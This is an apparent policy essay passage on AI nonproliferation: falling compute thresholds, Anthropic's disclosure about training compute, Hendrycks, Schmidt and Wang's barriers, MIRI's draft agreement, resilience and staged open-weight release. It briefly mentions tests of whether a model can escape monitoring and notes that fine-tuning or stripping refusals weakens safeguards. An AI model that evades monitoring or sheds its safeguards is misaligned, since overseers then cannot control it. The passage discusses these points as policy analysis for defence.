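Suppose a capability takes C₀ operations to train today, and better methods divide that requirement by *g* each year. A compute limit that keeps the capability out of reach must then fall to

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after *t* years. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. The table also gives the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the training in 90 days, assuming that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

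| Years from now | Threshold, 3-fold yearly gain | H100s needed | Threshold, 6-fold yearly gain | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prices 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips for the first run cost $1 billion. Five years later, at the sixfold rate, the chips needed to reach the same capability would cost about $130,000, which a small business could afford. Falling chip prices would reduce that cost further.

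At the sixfold rate, the regulator would have to halve the threshold about every four and a half months. If it reviewed the threshold only once a year, as California does, developers could end each year building models within the limit that would have taken six times as much compute when the year began. Each reduction would also extend the rules to people who were previously exempt, nearly all of whom have no interest in the dangerous use.

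The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall fastest just after that capability first appears. A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its high estimate depends mainly on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. The objection is fair if the estimate is meant to measure progress in methods, but a regulator's threshold based on a wasteful first model would still soon be far too high.

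### What Anthropic's disclosure means for compute thresholds

A compute threshold can also be too high from the start. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, said that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家. Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10^25 would cover more models, but at a sixfold yearly gain, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would newly cover more of its models than of most other companies'. This points to a general weakness of compute thresholds, which cover efficient developers later than wasteful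 ones.

The disclosure also worries people who hope for an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls the disclosure "really bad news" for proposals that depend on verifying compute. One of these, called Plan A, would let everyone see new training methods because authorities would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier to run, so a pause could not last as long.

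Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, was less alarmed. Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since had cut the requirement to a third. Copying it would then still take 10^26 operations. Even on those figures, one more improvement of the same size would put a copy well below the threshold.

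Regulators could try to measure capability instead. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic proposes combining tests of what a finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Outside evaluators would have access to the labs' internal work. Kaplan rejects pretraining loss as the sole measure, partly because Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

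A capability threshold doesn't have to fall every year, but testers can examine a model only after somebody has trained it, and only if they know it exists. Compute is still the best way to find developers before they train a model, so a regulator would also need a compute threshold, which would still have to fall.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

The most detailed plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Terrorists and small pariah states are harder to deter, so for them the plan relies on three kinds of barrier:

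- Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and owners would report each resale. Inspectors would check the chips in person and confirm that owners had destroyed obsolete ones. Chips could also report their location and switch themselves off after an unauthorised move.
- Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft. Governments would also agree to ban the release of weights for models as capable as an expert virologist.
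- AI security covers models that people use through a company. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers, and check the identity of scientists who need sensitive help. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be partly liable for catastrophic misuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect every barrier to fail sometimes, so they rely on several. If limits on chips, security against theft and a company's filters each independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. But an open-weight release weakens all three at once. A terrorist who downloads a model doesn't have to steal it or get past a company's filters, and may need only a few chips to run it.

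The barriers would also weaken at different speeds. Hendrycks and colleagues support compute security by citing a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its test performance. This correlation is a good reason to expect chip controls to limit who can train the best models. But it doesn't show that the controls would keep a fixed capability scarce, because the number of chips needed to train it could fall from 32,000 to four in five years.

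A ban on releasing models with expert-level virology skills could last longer, because only the few developers able to train such models would have to cooperate. But governments would have to define what counts as expert-level. If the standard is performance on written tests, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI deliberately made more dangerous may have met it in August 2025, because it roughly matched o3, which outscored most expert virologists. If the standard is practical help to a novice in a laboratory, nobody knows whether an open-weight model has met it.

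Most people would notice little surveillance under this plan, but it would affect chip owners, virologists and employees of AI companies much more. Hendrycks and colleagues would relax legal limits on background checks and let companies share information about employees dismissed as serious security risks. They would not try to keep out spies from the most capable states. Keeping them out could require removing foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals alone make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

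### How far apart are Hendrycks and Toner?

Toner rejects the plan, which she interprets as an attempt to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. She is open to using all three barriers in a broader strategy, and thinks chips that report how people use them might help the United States and China verify an agreement. But she objects to using these tools to keep a fixed level of capability from spreading for more than a couple of years.

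The April 2025 version of *Superintelligence Strategy* is less absolute than her description of the plan. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and want governments to use the time it gains to protect infrastructure and stockpile equipment. Both sides want to gain time for defence, but they disagree about how strict the controls should be and how much time those controls can realistically gain.

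The consequences of not doing the defensive work matter more than either side's preferred timetable. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that policymakers will pay for resilience once AI is more prominent and has made their economies richer. If policymakers don't, the controls will have no safe end date, and governments will have to keep extending them to more people. Under Toner's approach, by contrast, the capability spreads whether or not anyone has prepared.

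### Restricting research as well as chips

A compute threshold has to fall because people keep discovering better ways to train models. MIRI's draft agreement is meant to stop those discoveries. Its main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but it would also make lesser capabilities harder to reproduce.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. On the assumptions behind the table, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster within the limit could not finish a prohibited run in any useful time.

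That safety margin depends on training methods staying the same. If they became six times more efficient each year, then after three years the same 16 chips could train a model as good as R1 in about a month. The drafters estimate a threefold yearly gain, which leads to the same problem more slowly. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, and the drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, or that it would be moral to. They also fear that a new invention might bring a sudden jump with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

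The coalition would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable, while permitting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. This would be harder to police now that AI systems do some of the research, because interviews can't uncover what an agent discovered on its own, using chips that its owner is allowed to keep.

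The agreement would last until researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Reaching that point might take decades. The drafters accept that the agreement could fail sooner because of secret state projects or countries that refuse to join. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would probably last a couple of years. The coalition would therefore use export controls and sanctions against outsiders, and if those failed, its members could act directly to disrupt a dangerous project.

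Even full compliance would do little about models already in circulation. The drafters acknowledge that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires more invasive measures. GLM-5.3 fits on about ten H100s, so a criminal gang could run it without exceeding the 16-chip limit.

The draft acknowledges that people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and monitoring of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. It argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a strong argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a weaker one for someone who mainly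 fears criminals with last year's model, because the agreement demands very large sacrifices and leaves that model available.

### Resilience without lasting restriction

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it everywhere at once, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead strengthen defences at many separate points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in the software of schools and hospitals.

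These measures work against attackers whichever AI model they use, if any, so governments wouldn't have to tighten them every time training became cheaper. But the measures do have to improve as attackers become more capable. They also involve some surveillance, but of people who order dangerous materials rather than everyone who owns a computer.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to a precedent in software. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws far faster than unaided people can. These tools became part of normal defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The transition was rough, and for a while teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

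Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that controls on AI would restrict useful work, as controls on encryption did. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI controls would start with licences for open releases and perhaps extend to limits on researchers' movements. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance how far the controls should go.

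But they don't reject every restriction. They regard chip export controls as modest, and think testing before release could usefully give defenders more time. They also concede that the US government is bad at the work resilience requires, which involves new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier. They reply that restrictions will gain only a few months, so governments will have to do the harder work anyway. This argument is convincing where adequate defences exist, but much less so where nobody knows how to build them.

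MIRI's draft agreement discusses that weakness. It says advanced AI is overwhelmingly likely to lead to at least one technology that is catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, the draft predicts a period when attackers have the necessary AI and defenders haven't finished securing their systems.

### If no defence is good enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world where anybody could make a nuclear explosion from simple materials. Toner's imaginary world, where a bomb needs less and less uranium, eventually becomes a world like this.

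Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position would almost certainly suffer devastation unless it changed three features of present-day life: states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law in secret, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He describes one possible remedy, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He doesn't claim that the world is vulnerable, and he warns that such powers could support tyranny.

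Simple arithmetic shows how control of a fixed capability approaches this extreme as the capability spreads. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-ten-million chance, *p*, of attempting an attack in a given year, and that every attempt the police miss succeeds. To hold successful attacks among *n* people to one a century on average, the police must stop this share of attempts:

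s = 1 − 0.01/(n × p)

If a million people have the capability, controls must stop 90% of attempts to misuse it. With ten million people, they must stop 99%, and with a billion, 99.99%. No police force stops anything like 99.99% of serious crimes, so control at that scale would require extraordinary surveillance.

The limiting case applies only if an attack is catastrophic, cheap, quick, hard to see and impossible to defend against. No AI capability demonstrated so far clearly meets all five conditions, though future technologies might. A biological attack requires someone to obtain materials and do weeks of laboratory work, so authorities can watch suppliers without watching everyone. A hacker can work quickly and in private, but people can repair software and restore many systems afterwards. Surveillance helps only if somebody can act on it in time. Toner notes that some people in AI safety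 have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer, and she asks those who don't want it to make that clear.

### Delaying open release

Toner supports a less drastic approach, which is to delay publishing the weights of models that reach a dangerous level. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system where a developer may open a model further once there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks.

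The delay applies to weights because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies. Licences don't solve this. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. They also cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

A staged release could work as follows:

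1. Before publication, independent testers compare the model with a fixed threshold, such as building complete attacks on up-to-date browsers. They remove its trained refusals and give it some further training, since users will do both.
2. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer may publish the weights.
3. If it reaches the threshold, the developer offers the public a guarded version and gives selected defenders fuller access.
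4. The developer publishes the weights on a set date, or once defenders have met a stated goal.

A set date gives everyone a deadline, but it will arrive even if defenders aren't ready. A goal avoids that problem but could turn the delay into a permanent ban, since some hospitals may never replace their old equipment. One compromise would be a date that a regulator could extend once, after publishing its reasons.

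The argument for waiting is that delay costs a few months of benefits, while a mistaken release can't be undone. Let *p* be the chance that immediate release would lead to a catastrophe that defenders could prevent if they had the extra time, and let H be the harm. Let *q* be the chance that nobody else publishes an equally capable model during the delay. If the delay lasts *m* months and open access is worth *b* a month, waiting is worthwhile when

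p × q × H > m × b

Suppose the harm would be $1 trillion and six months of open access would be worth $6 billion. If no one else can publish an equivalent, a six-month delay is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.6%. If there is only a 10% chance that everyone else will wait, *p* has to be above 6%.

A delay therefore lasts only as long as other developers also wait. If one country requires a year's wait and a company elsewhere publishes an equal model after five months, the capability's spread is delayed by only five months. For now, only a few companies would have to agree to wait, which is far easier than tracking every chip. As training becomes cheaper, more developers will be able to break the agreement, so even a well-designed delay can postpone the spread of each capability only for a while.

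Delay also has a drawback that the inequality leaves out. Before release, the developer can keep using the unrestricted model internally, while outsiders have less opportunity to learn how it behaves. A rule that postpones release should therefore require the developer to let independent testers examine the model throughout the delay.
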